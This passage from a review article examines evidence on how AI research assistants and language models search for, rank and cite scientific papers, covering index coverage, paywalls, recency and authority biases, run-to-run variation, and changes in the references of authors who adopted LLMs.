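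These limits strongly favour papers with full text, which can fill 256 of the 276 places although they make up only about a ninth of the collection. *Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) reports that papers in the full-text index receive 85% of Asta's citations, or on average roughly 40 times as many per paper as those with only an abstract. Some of this gap probably reflects demand, since AI researchers are Asta's largest group of users and often post their papers online for free. But a 10,000-word open paper also has about 20 snippets that could match a question, while an equally relevant paywalled paper has only its abstract. Asta can still cite a paywalled paper if it has the abstract and quotes a passage that mentions the paper.

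Ai2 publishes counts of the papers that Asta cites. By late October 2025, Asta had cited 2.1 million papers, and Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that 55.2% of them dated from 2020 or later. This is weak evidence of recency bias, because authors also cite a lot of recent work. Hook (2026) found in *The machine use of human beings* that about 45% of the references in journal articles go to work from the previous five years, and the period since 2020 was nearly six years long. The Asta figure also counts each cited paper once, so a classic with 900 citations has no more weight than a new paper with one.

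The most common sources of the papers Asta cited were arXiv, with 53,903 papers, and the journal *PLoS ONE*, with 32,345. Both are free to read, which fits the idea that papers with available full text have an advantage. But together they supplied only 4% of the total, and *PLoS ONE* publishes so many papers that it would rank high even if papers were picked at random.

Searching seems to reduce the preference for famous papers. In the audit's first round, 28 of the 262 references had no citations and only 56 had more than 100. When Naser's models named papers mostly from memory, the median confirmed reference had at least 359 citations. This comparison is rough because the studies differed in their questions and fields, but the gap is large.

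Asta also spreads its citations more evenly than human authors do. Atmakuri and colleagues compared Asta's citations from March to September 2025 with an equally large random sample of citations from papers published in those months. They included only papers that both Asta and human authors had cited and that had full text in the index. The most cited 1% of papers received 23.2% of human authors' citations and 10.4% of Asta's. These figures come from a November 2026 correction. The original version gave 30.6% for human authors because it compared unequal numbers of citations.

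This measures concentration rather than popularity bias, because Atmakuri and colleagues ranked papers by the citations they gained in those months, not by how famous they already were. An assistant that cited the same 1,000 famous papers equally often would score as perfectly even. Authors may also cite a few standard papers whatever their topic, whereas Asta cites a paper only when it is relevant to the question.

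The papers an assistant cites also depend on what users ask. The five papers Asta cites most are all about language processing, probably more because of its users' questions than because of how it ranks papers. The public dataset, Ai2's *Asta AI Citation Logs* (2025), lists how many queries led Asta to cite each paper but not the queries themselves, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of Asta's ranking from that of users' questions.

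### Paywalls

Older papers are less likely to be open access. Hook analysed 124 million journal articles published from 1945 to 2025 and classed 30% as open, compared with 61% of those from 2025 alone. The overall share rises to 40% if it includes articles that publishers let people read free without granting a licence. A tool that picked open articles at random would therefore cite newer work, on average, than one that picked at random from the whole literature.

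The contents of paywalled papers can reach an assistant through open papers that cite and summarise them. Hook found that 44% of subscription articles have at least one citation from an open paper, 14% are cited only by other subscription articles, and 41% have no citations. The median wait for a first citation from an open paper fell from 13 years for subscription articles published in 1990 to one year for those published in 2020. Hook, whose employer owns the database used in the study, concludes that direct access to subscription articles now gives machine readers much less of an advantage than it once did.

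That conclusion assumes that one citation is enough to convey a paper's result, which Hook acknowledges is optimistic. In 2000, physicists reported a new kind of composite material with unusual electromagnetic properties. The early open papers that cited their report described what the team had built, but not its exact geometry or the frequencies at which it worked. Two papers from 2005 also credited the report with demonstrating negative refraction, which a separate paper reported in 2001. An assistant that could read only the open papers might repeat this mistake. It might also lead its user to cite a paper that summarised a finding instead of the one that reported it.

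Missing papers can also make old results look new. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that AI agents cannot check a result against earlier work they cannot access.

### What a library login changed

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran their library-login test in the summer of 2026 with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents that run on the user's computer and can operate its browser. The table shows how many of the 102 Spanish plume articles each agent found.

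| | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles found, of 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Share found, published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Share found, published from 2020 | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Logging in almost eliminated Codex's tendency to find recent articles more often than old ones. Claude Code found more articles from both periods when logged in, but the gap between recent and old articles grew. Access therefore explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The percentages for older articles are imprecise because only 18 of the 102 articles appeared before 2000.

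Three chatbots with deep research functions searched for the same articles. Without controlled library access, these chatbots and the two coding agents together found 57 of the 102 articles. They found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

A tool cannot always read a free article. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before login. Codex got through and found eight. The publisher of the magazine *Weather* provides articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which a text search cannot match. The five tools found two of the 11 *Weather* articles from those years and seven of 11 from other journals.

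Logging in also got the agents past some of these website blocks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of subscriptions. Each agent ran only once under each condition, on a single topic. The task also depended unusually heavily on full text, because the agents had to find every article containing an exact phrase that most of the articles mentioned only in passing. Not having a login would probably matter less to a researcher who wanted just the main papers on the Spanish plume.

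### When the index holds the paper but the search misses it

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes a research system limited to open-access papers, warns that such systems may miss about half of the relevant literature in some fields. As support, it cites Lau and Golder's *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025), which found that Elicit identified only 39.5% of relevant studies on average, compared with 94.5% for traditional searches. But that study's detailed results suggest that limited access to papers was not the main reason Elicit missed studies.

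Lau and Golder tested Elicit in early 2025 on the questions from four published health reviews. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 records it ranked as most relevant and then screened them. Across the four reviews, 91 of the studies that the human reviewers had included were not among the selected records. Most of these, 76, were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searched, and 51 of the 76 were open access. Elicit's screening then rejected another 34 studies that the reviewers had included.

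The comparison favours the traditional searches, because most of the studies on the list of relevant studies were ones they had found. Elicit also identified 11 relevant studies that the original reviews had missed. Four were fertility trials that were not indexed in MEDLINE or Embase, two major medical databases. About 42% of the studies Elicit selected were relevant, compared with about 8% of the records that the human reviewers had to screen. An assistant can be a good way to find a few relevant papers quickly, even if it can't reliably establish that no others exist.

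### Subjects, languages and formats

Coverage also varies by subject. According to Ai2's *Getting Started Guide*, the index behind Asta's reports covers computer science, medicine, environmental science and biology. Asta may therefore answer a question about law or philosophy using only related work from those four fields.

There is little direct evidence on how a paper's language affects whether the tools find it. Three of the reviews Elicit selected for a question about vaping were not available in English, so an English query can find work in other languages. But Lau and Golder did not measure how much of that work Elicit missed, and the Spanish plume test used an English phrase.

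Searching with AI does not necessarily favour papers over books. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that users of Microsoft's Bing search engine opened books at a 26% higher rate after Bing added AI chat. But Bing searches the open web, while an assistant that searches a catalogue of papers will miss any book, forum post or company lab report not listed there.

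### The same question, different papers

When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa repeated their ten questions four days later, Asta again cited between 34% and 95% of its original references, depending on the question. The least stable answer was about whether open access increases citations. It had 38 references in the first round and 29 in the second, and 13 of the 54 distinct references appeared in both (a Jaccard index of 0.24). In the most stable answer, on approaches to research evaluation, 21 of 27 did (0.78). The audit ran each question only twice and covered one field, so it can't establish how much the references usually change.

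The same question can return different papers when it is repeated, because several steps in a search can vary. In Tay's informal test of repeated questions in April 2025, the language models in the Web of Science and Primo assistants wrote a different keyword query about one time in five, and the one in Scopus AI did so about half the time. Many tools that search by meaning can also return slightly different papers each time, because they use an approximate method that is faster than comparing the query with every stored embedding. For four of the ten repeated questions, Asta also assigned the question to a slightly different field of study.

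This instability makes a search hard to reproduce, a serious problem for a systematic review. But it also gives more papers a chance to be seen. Two researchers who each received one of the two answers about open access would have 54 different papers between them, whereas a tool that gave the same answer each time would have given both the same 38. Someone who sees only one answer cannot tell which of its references would appear again.

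### Experts and assistants find different papers

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared the papers that experts and AI tools selected for eight planned research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic chose up to 50 important papers, 194 in all. Students new to the topic gave a short description of the project to the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini, all of which could search online.

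The tools' selections barely overlapped with the experts'. Only 18 of the 157 references from ChatGPT Deep Research matched the experts' choices, but the experts judged 119 of the other 139 relevant to their projects. The other two tools also found many relevant papers that were not on the experts' lists, along with more irrelevant ones than ChatGPT did. Almost half of Gemini's references were irrelevant.

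The true overlap was probably somewhat larger, because Hell and colleagues counted a match only if the expert and the tool had put the paper in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited". The cap of 50 papers also means two good searches of a large literature could produce quite different lists.

Hell and colleagues noticed that the tools stayed close to the keywords in the project description, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring research areas. For a project on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe, the expert included general papers on the underlying field theory, but the tools mostly returned papers about cosmological models. The researchers repeated this search in July 2026 with a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. All its references were accurate, but it found only four of the expert's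 14 papers, the same number as ChatGPT-4o. One project is too few to show whether newer models search more like experts.

### How early results steer a search

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a deep research agent's early reading affects the rest of its search. They gave agents the same documents about a claim, with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. Each document had a score from −1 to +1 for how strongly it opposed or supported the claim.

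Suppose six of ten studies find that naps help memory (scored +1) and four find that they harm it (−1). The average score is 0.2, so the evidence slightly favours naps overall. An agent that reads only the first four studies will get an average of +1 if the supporting studies come first and −1 if the opposing ones do.

Xiao and colleagues ran a publicly available agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debatable claims, running each search with documents in two different orders. After the agent had read two documents, the average score of what it had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read pointed in a different direction from the full set. Both versions of each search began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs, and the sequences of documents chosen differed in 75%.

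With two other models and 200 questions from medical reviews, the difference between the two orders was smaller, at 0.24 after up to four documents. Ordinary search engines do not sort results by which side they support, so the shifts in everyday use are probably smaller still. The scores also measure only what the agents read, and an agent might notice that its evidence was one-sided and say so in its report.

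Checking each citation in a report would not reveal this problem, because every cited document could support its sentence while the opposing evidence remained unread. Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate what the full set of documents supports from the few that the agent read. A model first predicts the score of every document in the set. The estimate then corrects the average prediction using the documents the agent opened:

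estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y_t − m_t) / (N p_t s_t)

Here m̄ is the average predicted score, K is the maximum number of rounds and N is the number of documents in the set. Y_t is the actual score of the document read in round t, and m_t is its predicted score. p_t is the probability that the agent would choose that document, and s_t is the probability that the search would last until that round. In a set of ten documents, random choice would give each a probability of 0.1. If the agent instead had a 0.5 probability of choosing a document, that document's correction would count a fifth as much as under random choice. The final version moves the result part of the way back towards m̄, because a few documents can otherwise change it too much.

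For the 36 claims, this method reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone, without any information from the agent's reading, had an error of 0.24, so nearly all the improvement came from estimating what the unread documents said. The method also requires a complete list of candidate documents and the probability that the agent would choose each one, which users of commercial assistants rarely have.

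## How models rank and choose among papers they are shown

After a search, a language model has to rank the candidates and choose among them. Researchers can study this step separately by giving a model a fixed set of papers or passages. Every candidate is then equally available, so the search index cannot explain a consistent preference for one kind of paper. Such experiments have varied the date on a text, the standing of its authors, its content and its layout.

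### Dates

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone can move a passage up a ranking. They took 129 queries from two public test collections and used a keyword search to find the top 100 passages for each. Seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of the open models LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5, first ranked the passages without dates. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the same model rank the list again. They dated the last-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier, back to 1 January 1926 for the first, so a model that ranked purely by date, newest first, would have reversed the list.

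No model came close to completely reversing the order, which would have made the average date of the top ten 90 years newer. The actual shift was between 0.8 and 4.8 years, depending on the model and the collection. LLaMA3-8B, a small model, had the largest shift, while GPT-4o's were 1.3 and 1.4 years. Larger models shifted the date less than smaller ones from the same company. But some individual passages moved by up to 95 places.

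Even these shifts may overstate the effect of dates, because almost any reordering would have made the top ten newer. The top ten passages carried the ten oldest dates, 1926 to 1935, so any passage that replaced one of them had to be newer. If the passage in 50th place (1975) replaced the one in tenth place (1935), the average would rise by four years, even if the model had ignored the dates. A random reshuffle would also make the bottom of the list older and leave the middle about the same. Fang and colleagues found this pattern and took it as a sign of recency bias. They do not report a second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much the order changes even when the model sees no dates.

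Their other experiment used pairs of passages that human judges had rated as equally relevant. A model chose the passage it considered more relevant in each pair. The researchers then dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. LLaMA3-8B reversed 25% of its choices, LLaMA3-70B 21%, Qwen2.5-7B 12% and Qwen2.5-72B 9%. This is a more direct test, because the newer date always went to the passage the model had rejected. But choices between equally relevant passages are often close, and adding any text to the prompt might change some of them. Giving both passages the same date would have measured that effect. If it had reversed 5% of LLaMA3-8B's choices, for example, only about 20 of the 25 percentage points would be due to recency.

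The passages were web text, not scientific papers, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier. There is less evidence on newer models, and it points to a smaller effect. When Alemohammad and colleagues gave papers random years between 2017 and 2022, the year explained under 2% of the differences in how often GPT-5 mini cited them. That range is realistic for an assistant choosing among recent papers, but the result does not show how the model would treat a paper from 1980.

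*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on legal questions, including some about laws as they stood before an amendment. With web search, a model did much better on recent questions of this kind than on older ones, probably because the search returned current versions of the laws. The evidence for a recency bias in the models themselves was mixed.

Models that cite from memory tend to choose older work than authors do. Liu and colleagues checked this result by having a second language model sort the citations by purpose. For five of the six models, the age gap was again largest where the citing sentence contrasted a paper with other work. A model could name old papers from memory and still favour new ones in a list of search results, but nobody seems to have tested both in the same current model.

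### Authority cues

Jinadu and colleagues gave eight models 250 computer science questions and had them choose the best of ten real papers for each. They then repeated the questions, changing the authority cues but keeping the titles and abstracts the same.

In the "swap" condition, the cues of prominent and obscure papers were switched. For a question about product reviews, a paper with 767 citations, published at NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, was given the cues of a paper with 60 citations from a little-known venue, and vice versa. In the "boost" condition, papers of middling standing were given more impressive cues. One paper's listed citations rose from 22 to 110, and the highest h-index listed among its authors rose from 4 to 77.

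The swap changed 39.2% of the models' choices and the boost changed 21.7%. These figures combine results from a neutral prompt and two prompts that told the models to ignore prestige. With the neutral prompt alone, the swap changed 44.2% of choices.

| Model | Choices changed by swap | Choices changed by boost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
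| Gemma 2 (9B) | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63.2% | 35.2% |

The first three are commercial models that were at or near the frontier when the researchers tested them, and the other five are small open models. An average over all eight therefore overstates the effect in the models most people use.

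Some choices would probably have changed even without the boost, and Jinadu and colleagues do not report a rerun with unchanged cues. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found that when GPT-5.4 generated its answers again from identical web pages, 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a page changed. That is more than the 12.4% of GPT-5.4's choices that changed after the boost, though the comparison is rough because choosing one paper out of ten is a different task.

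Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the swap, because it should change about as many choices after the boost as after the swap. Even if every change after the boost were random, the swap would still have caused about 10 changes per 100 choices beyond those due to chance in GPT-5.4, 11 in Gemini 3 Flash and 13 in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why the swap and the boost point in different directions

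After the boost, 68.2% of the changes went to a paper with a higher authority score, as one would expect if prestige attracts models. After the swap, only 40.9% did. This lower figure is more likely to reflect the models' original choices than an avoidance of prestige. Over half of those choices were top-tier papers, so most of the alternatives had lower scores, and a model that switched at random would usually pick a lower-scoring paper.

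The swap moves prestige from some papers to others. A model may drop a paper that has lost its impressive cues and choose any of the other nine, including an obscure one whose abstract fits the question. The boost only adds prestige, so a model that changes its choice is more likely to switch to a boosted paper.

The models' choices by tier are easier to interpret. In the table below, each paper stays in its original tier whatever cues it carries.

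| Original tier | Choices with real cues | Choices after swap | Choices after boost | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 52.1% | 32.5% | 49.1% | 30% |
| Middle | 20.8% | 29.0% | 22.8% | 30% |
| Low | 11.8% | 20.2% | 12.0% | 20% |
| New papers (2024–2026) | 15.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% | 20% |

After the swap, the top tier's share of the choices fell to 32.5%, close to what random choice would give. If the models had judged papers only by their titles and abstracts, the top tier would have kept about 52%. Much of the models' preference for famous papers therefore came from the cues.

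The boost had a much smaller effect, raising the middle tier's share by two percentage points. Models chose boosted papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. (Jinadu and colleagues say the boost altered one paper in each set, but this chance rate implies two or three.) The three commercial models chose boosted papers slightly less often than chance. They may still have responded to the boost, because models generally chose middle-tier papers less often than chance even without it. It would be better to compare each model's choices of the same papers before and after the boost, but the results by model do not include the earlier choices.

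### Which cues matter

Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which all ten candidates had the same title and abstract and differed only in authority cues. From 15,000 results, they estimated how much each cue contributed to the models' choices. Venue had a weight of 35%, the authors' median h-index 29%, their highest h-index 19%, citation count 14% and affiliation 3%. They suggest that venue has a strong influence because names such as NeurIPS, a major AI conference, are short and common, and often appear next to judgements of quality in training text.

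These weights describe only the relative importance of the cues. Together, the five cues barely improved predictions of which candidate a model would choose, scoring 0.033 on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The pilot used only three small open models, and larger ones may respond to different cues.

Users could not have learned from the explanations that venue influenced the models' choices. About 18% of explanations mentioned a paper's standing or newness. Of these mentions, most concerned citations or impact, 14% concerned newness and fewer than 3% concerned venue. Only 8% of GPT-5.4's explanations mentioned standing or newness, although the swap changed 22% of its choices.

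In *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026), favouring recent or highly cited papers generally reduced the share of review articles' references that a search system found. The system searches by meaning, and the study combined its ranking with a second ranking, by either citation count or recency, using many different weights. Among papers on similar subjects, citation count and recency were therefore poor guides to what the reviews had cited. This weakens one argument that could justify favouring recent or highly cited papers, which is that they are more often the right ones to cite.

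That result is evidence against the citation bonus that some assistants add to their rankings. But review authors try to cover a subject broadly, and someone with room for only five references might have better reasons to choose well-known papers.

### A preference that eleven models share

Models favor highly cited papers even when they cannot see real authority cues. When Alemohammad and colleagues hid or invented such cues for papers on knowledge distillation, the most cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance.

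Each of the 120 papers appeared in about 30 tasks. The top twelve papers received 30.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations, or about 30 each, so the model cited them nearly every time they appeared. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. A model that treated all the papers alike would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of never citing a given paper.

The models largely agreed on which papers to favour. For each model, the researchers calculated how much more or less often it cited each paper than chance would predict. The average correlation between two models was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for random noise. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company and from 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies. In 2.5% of the cases where a paper appeared in a task, all eleven models cited it. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened in about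 five cases per million.

Jinadu and colleagues found similar agreement. On average, two models shown the same ten papers chose the same one 44% of the time, and pairs of the three commercial models did so 61% to 63% of the time. Random choices would match about 10% of the time. But those models could see authority cues, and some papers answered the question better.

In the experiment without cues, the models favoured papers about the core methods of distillation over papers that applied it. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the favourites, and a paper on 3D object detection was among those the models avoided. A keyword score for how much an abstract focuses on methods correlated at 0.54 with the models' shared preference. This preference may be sound judgement, because the models were asked for a review or position piece on distillation in general. A prompt about speech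 recognition might have produced different favourites.

The models may still have favoured famous papers they had learned about in training. To test whether the models were recognising the wording, the researchers had other models rewrite every title and abstract, then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini. For the four rewrites that best kept the meaning while replacing the wording, GPT-5 mini's new preferences correlated with its old ones at 0.96 to 1.00. In another test, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a record with a different author, year and place in the lists, and the preference moved with the text.

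GPT-5 mini was therefore responding to the meaning of the text, but it might still recognise a well-known paper from a description of its method. In later rounds, which included papers written by the models, the correlation between models was 0.20 for those papers, compared with 0.68 for the real ones. The models could not have seen the new papers in training, so this fits the idea that they had absorbed the same views about the real literature. But the new papers may also have differed less from one another, which would lower the correlation too.

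A random draw is also a strict baseline, because human authors do not cite at random either. Atmakuri and colleagues found that Asta spread its citations more evenly than human authors did. So a model can be far more selective than a random draw and still cite at least as wide a range of papers as researchers would have.

### How much the expert comparison proves

To find out whether any competent reader would share the models' preference, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the same tasks to their eight experts. The most cited tenth of papers made up 18.9% of the experts' selections, compared with 18.7% expected by chance. On the same tasks, those papers received between 24.5% and 31.9% of the models' citations. The models also wrote an article, while the experts only selected papers, but this does not explain the difference, because the share was still between 22.9% and 34.5% when the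 models only selected papers.

One person completed 41 of the tasks, so the result mostly describes a single reader. In the tasks completed by the other seven people, the top tenth received 31.4% of citations, compared with 29.8% expected by chance. With so few tasks, a moderate shared preference would be hard to detect.

The researchers estimate that any preference in the experts' combined choices was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. They call this a sensitivity bound, not a formal confidence limit. Combining people's choices can also hide individual preferences. If one expert favours theory and another favours speech recognition, their preferences will partly cancel out.

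The main participant's choices were also indistinguishable from random when the researchers analysed them separately. This is surprising for someone who knows the field, but it may reflect the task more than the participant's expertise. The prompt named a broad subject but no particular question, so many sets of ten papers might have served equally well. An expert with an argument to make would have had stronger reasons to prefer some papers over others.

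At least one knowledgeable reader did not share the models' preference, so the abstracts do not make that preference inevitable. The experiment cannot show how much experts usually agree. A better test would have 20 or more experts complete the same tasks on a specific question, to compare agreement among people with agreement among models. The evidence that the models agree with one another is much stronger and does not depend on the experts.

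### Names, order and layout

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether models favour male or female authors. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku each received the titles and abstracts of 660 papers from 22 fields, along with a list of 20 to 48 works that each paper had cited. In the main tests, the model selected the ten most relevant works from each list. The study replaced the real authors' names with clearly male or female ones, and each work appeared under both, so differences in content could not explain the results.

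GPT-4o was about 9% more likely to select a work by men when men were the minority in the list than a work by women when women were the minority. The Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the list, by roughly 3% to 6%. No model showed a significant difference when the list contained equal numbers of works by men and women. These effects are small, and they may not apply to current models because the training data of all four models ended before April 2024.

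Names may matter in other ways too. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the invented surnames and years together explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and most of this came from the surnames. The researchers checked the length, first letter and prefix of the names, but none of these explained the effect.

Selvam and Ghosh studied the order and layout of web pages. GPT-5.4 searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions, and the researchers found 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and appeared to support the same fact, so the model could have cited either one. A later human check confirmed this for 103 of the pairs. The researchers swapped the two pages' positions or changed the layout of one, kept the rest of the search the same, and had GPT-5.4 write its final answer again.

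In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85% of the pages in first place and 43% of those in fifth. Most of this gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first. Placing the same page above its competitor raised its chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A second set of 56 pairs showed no average effect. There is stronger evidence that position affects human readers. Economists gave 27% more citations to papers that came first in a weekly email.

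To test layout, another model wrote two versions of one page in each pair with the same facts, one in continuous prose and the other with headings, short paragraphs, and lists or a table. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version about 0.5 more times per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.7 citations. The total number of citations did not rise and the competing page did not lose any, so the gain probably came from other pages. Layout had no clear effect on whether the page was cited at least once (an increase of 4.5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.4 to 10.4).

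The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When the researchers put the exact words of the prose version into a list, the results were inconsistent, so the effect may not come from layout alone.

The experiment did not include scientific papers, but assistants also read papers as extracted text, which may keep or lose headings and tables. If the result holds for papers, one that converts cleanly into structured text could be mentioned more often in an answer than a scanned one with the same findings. This would make it more prominent to the user but might not change the reference list, which includes each paper only once.

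## What has changed in the references of published papers

A study of 101.6 million citations found that researchers who began writing with language models cited newer and slightly less famous work. By contrast, models that cite from memory favour famous papers. Experiments on models can show what an AI research assistant might suggest, but not what researchers will decide to cite.

### What readers opened

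*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) contains separate analyses of the earlier papers people open and those they cite.

For the first, the researchers had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, including which website had sent each reader there. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search tool based on GPT-4. Kusumegi and colleagues compared what readers arriving from Bing opened before and after the launch. They used readers arriving from Google to allow for changes that affected everyone, such as a rush of papers on a popular topic. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

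effect = (Bing after − Bing before) − (Google after − Google before)

By this measure, the median age of the papers that Bing's readers opened fell by 0.18 years. They also opened books at a 26.3% higher rate and chose papers with fewer citations.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Bing's AI. But people may have changed what they used Bing for. If they started taking exploratory questions to Bing and kept Google for papers they already knew by name, Bing's readers would open more new and obscure papers even if its AI did not favour them. The records also show which search engine a reader used but not whether they used its chat function, so the effect on those who did could be larger.

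### What authors cited

For the second analysis, the researchers studied papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (a similar site for biology) and SSRN (for social science, law and the humanities). They could not observe who used language models, so they inferred it from wording. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They flagged later abstracts whose vocabulary resembled the rewrites, and counted an author as an adopter from their first flagged paper onwards.

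The change was measured with an event study, which lines authors up by adoption date, here the date of each author's first flagged abstract. That date might be May 2023 for one author and January 2024 for another. The researchers compared each adopter's references before and after that date, then subtracted the change over the same period among similar authors with no flagged abstracts. Because each adopter is compared with their own past, an author who has always cited newer work than their colleagues have would not create an effect.

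| Archive | Citations to books | Median reference age | Citation counts of referenced works |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +14.1% | −0.436 years | −4.29% |
| bioRxiv | +7.8% | −0.222 years | −0.80% |
| SSRN | +2.5% (not significant) | −0.422 years | −0.92% (not significant) |
| All three | +11.9% | −0.379 years | −2.34% |

Adopters' references became about four and a half months younger overall, and the shift appeared in all three archives. Citation counts also fell, but only very slightly outside arXiv.

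That fall could mean that adopters became less attracted to famous papers, or only that they cited newer ones. Kusumegi and colleagues averaged log(citations + 1) over each author's references, using raw citation counts, which are usually lower for newer papers. An author who kept citing the most famous papers from each year, but switched to more recent years, would show the same fall. Citation percentiles within each publication year would separate the two explanations.

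The researchers also conclude that adopters draw on "a more diverse knowledge base", but none of their three outcomes counts how many different works adopters cite as a group. If a thousand adopters all started citing the same new book, the results would look like those in the table.

Invented references, which often have recent dates, cannot explain the shift towards newer work. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the team evaluated only citations it could confirm as real.

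### Writing with AI and searching with AI

Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They acknowledge that their detector analyzes only abstracts, cannot identify which co-author used a language model, and probably misses authors who heavily edit the model's output. Authors also choose whether and when to start using a language model, so something else about them may have changed at the same time.

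A flagged abstract is evidence that researchers used AI to write, but it doesn't show whether they also used it to find papers. The two uses tend to go together. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to use it for other research tasks, including finding information. But many people may only want help with their English. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 74 of 75 AI users polished text with it, while 73% of respondents prepared their references with Google Scholar's "Cite" button. That button only formats a reference, so we can't tell from its use how they found the paper.

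Writing with AI could make references look newer without changing which papers an author cites. If a language model helps someone finish a manuscript three months sooner, the same reference list will be 0.25 years younger when the paper appears, which would be about two thirds of the 0.379-year shift. None of these studies measured how long authors took to write their papers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

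Another problem is that the adoption date can produce a false rise in the number of papers an author writes, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. If the detector flags each paper with a probability of 20%, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 20% chance of becoming an "adopter" that month. For an author who posts three, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Adoption dates therefore tend to fall in busy months. The months before adoption contain no flagged papers, so they tend to be quiet. Output then seems to rise after adoption even if the author's habits have not changed.

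Renault and colleagues confirmed this with arXiv data. Their reconstruction of the original detector gave an average rise of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 43%. The rise was still 0.30 when they flagged papers at random instead, and it was 0.37 when they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find".

The researchers did not test their results about references. Random flags should not make references look newer, because posting more papers in a month does not by itself lower the average age of their references. But a detector that reacts to subject matter could make them look newer. If an author moved to a fast-growing subject whose usual vocabulary resembles AI writing, the detector would date the author's adoption of AI to the move, and the newer references would seem to result from AI. Researchers could check for this by repeating the analysis of reference age with flags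 for ordinary words.

### Citing habits from before ChatGPT

People who use AI to write may have cited differently before they started. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, looked for such differences among 71,133 authors who had published at least one first-author paper in English every year from 2023 to September 2026.

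They gave each author a score for "resistance" to AI, which is the share of abstracts they expected to show signs of AI minus the share that did:

resistance = average of (predicted probability − observed result)

The observed result is 1 if the detector classes an abstract as AI-assisted and 0 if not. The prediction accounts for the author's field, country, career length, output and team size, the publication date, and how AI-like the author's abstracts were before 2023. If an author publishes four abstracts, each with a predicted probability of 50%, and the detector flags one, the score is 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25. A positive score means fewer signs of AI than expected. It does not prove that the author objects to AI, or even avoids it, since careful editing could remove the signs.

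Chen and colleagues then compared authors who had positive scores in both 2023–24 and 2025–26 to those who had zero or negative scores in both periods. The table shows how the "resistant" group's references differed, after adjusting for characteristics such as field and career length. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| | Before 2023 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | Pre-2023 gap as a share of the 2023–24 gap |
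|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reference age (years) | +0.75 | +1.47 | +1.59 | 51% |
| Median reference age (years) | +0.52 | +1.16 | +1.29 | 45% |
| Subfields in a reference list | −0.29 | −0.61 | −0.71 | 47% |
| References the author had cited before (percentage points) | +3.2 | +6.7 | +7.9 | 48% |

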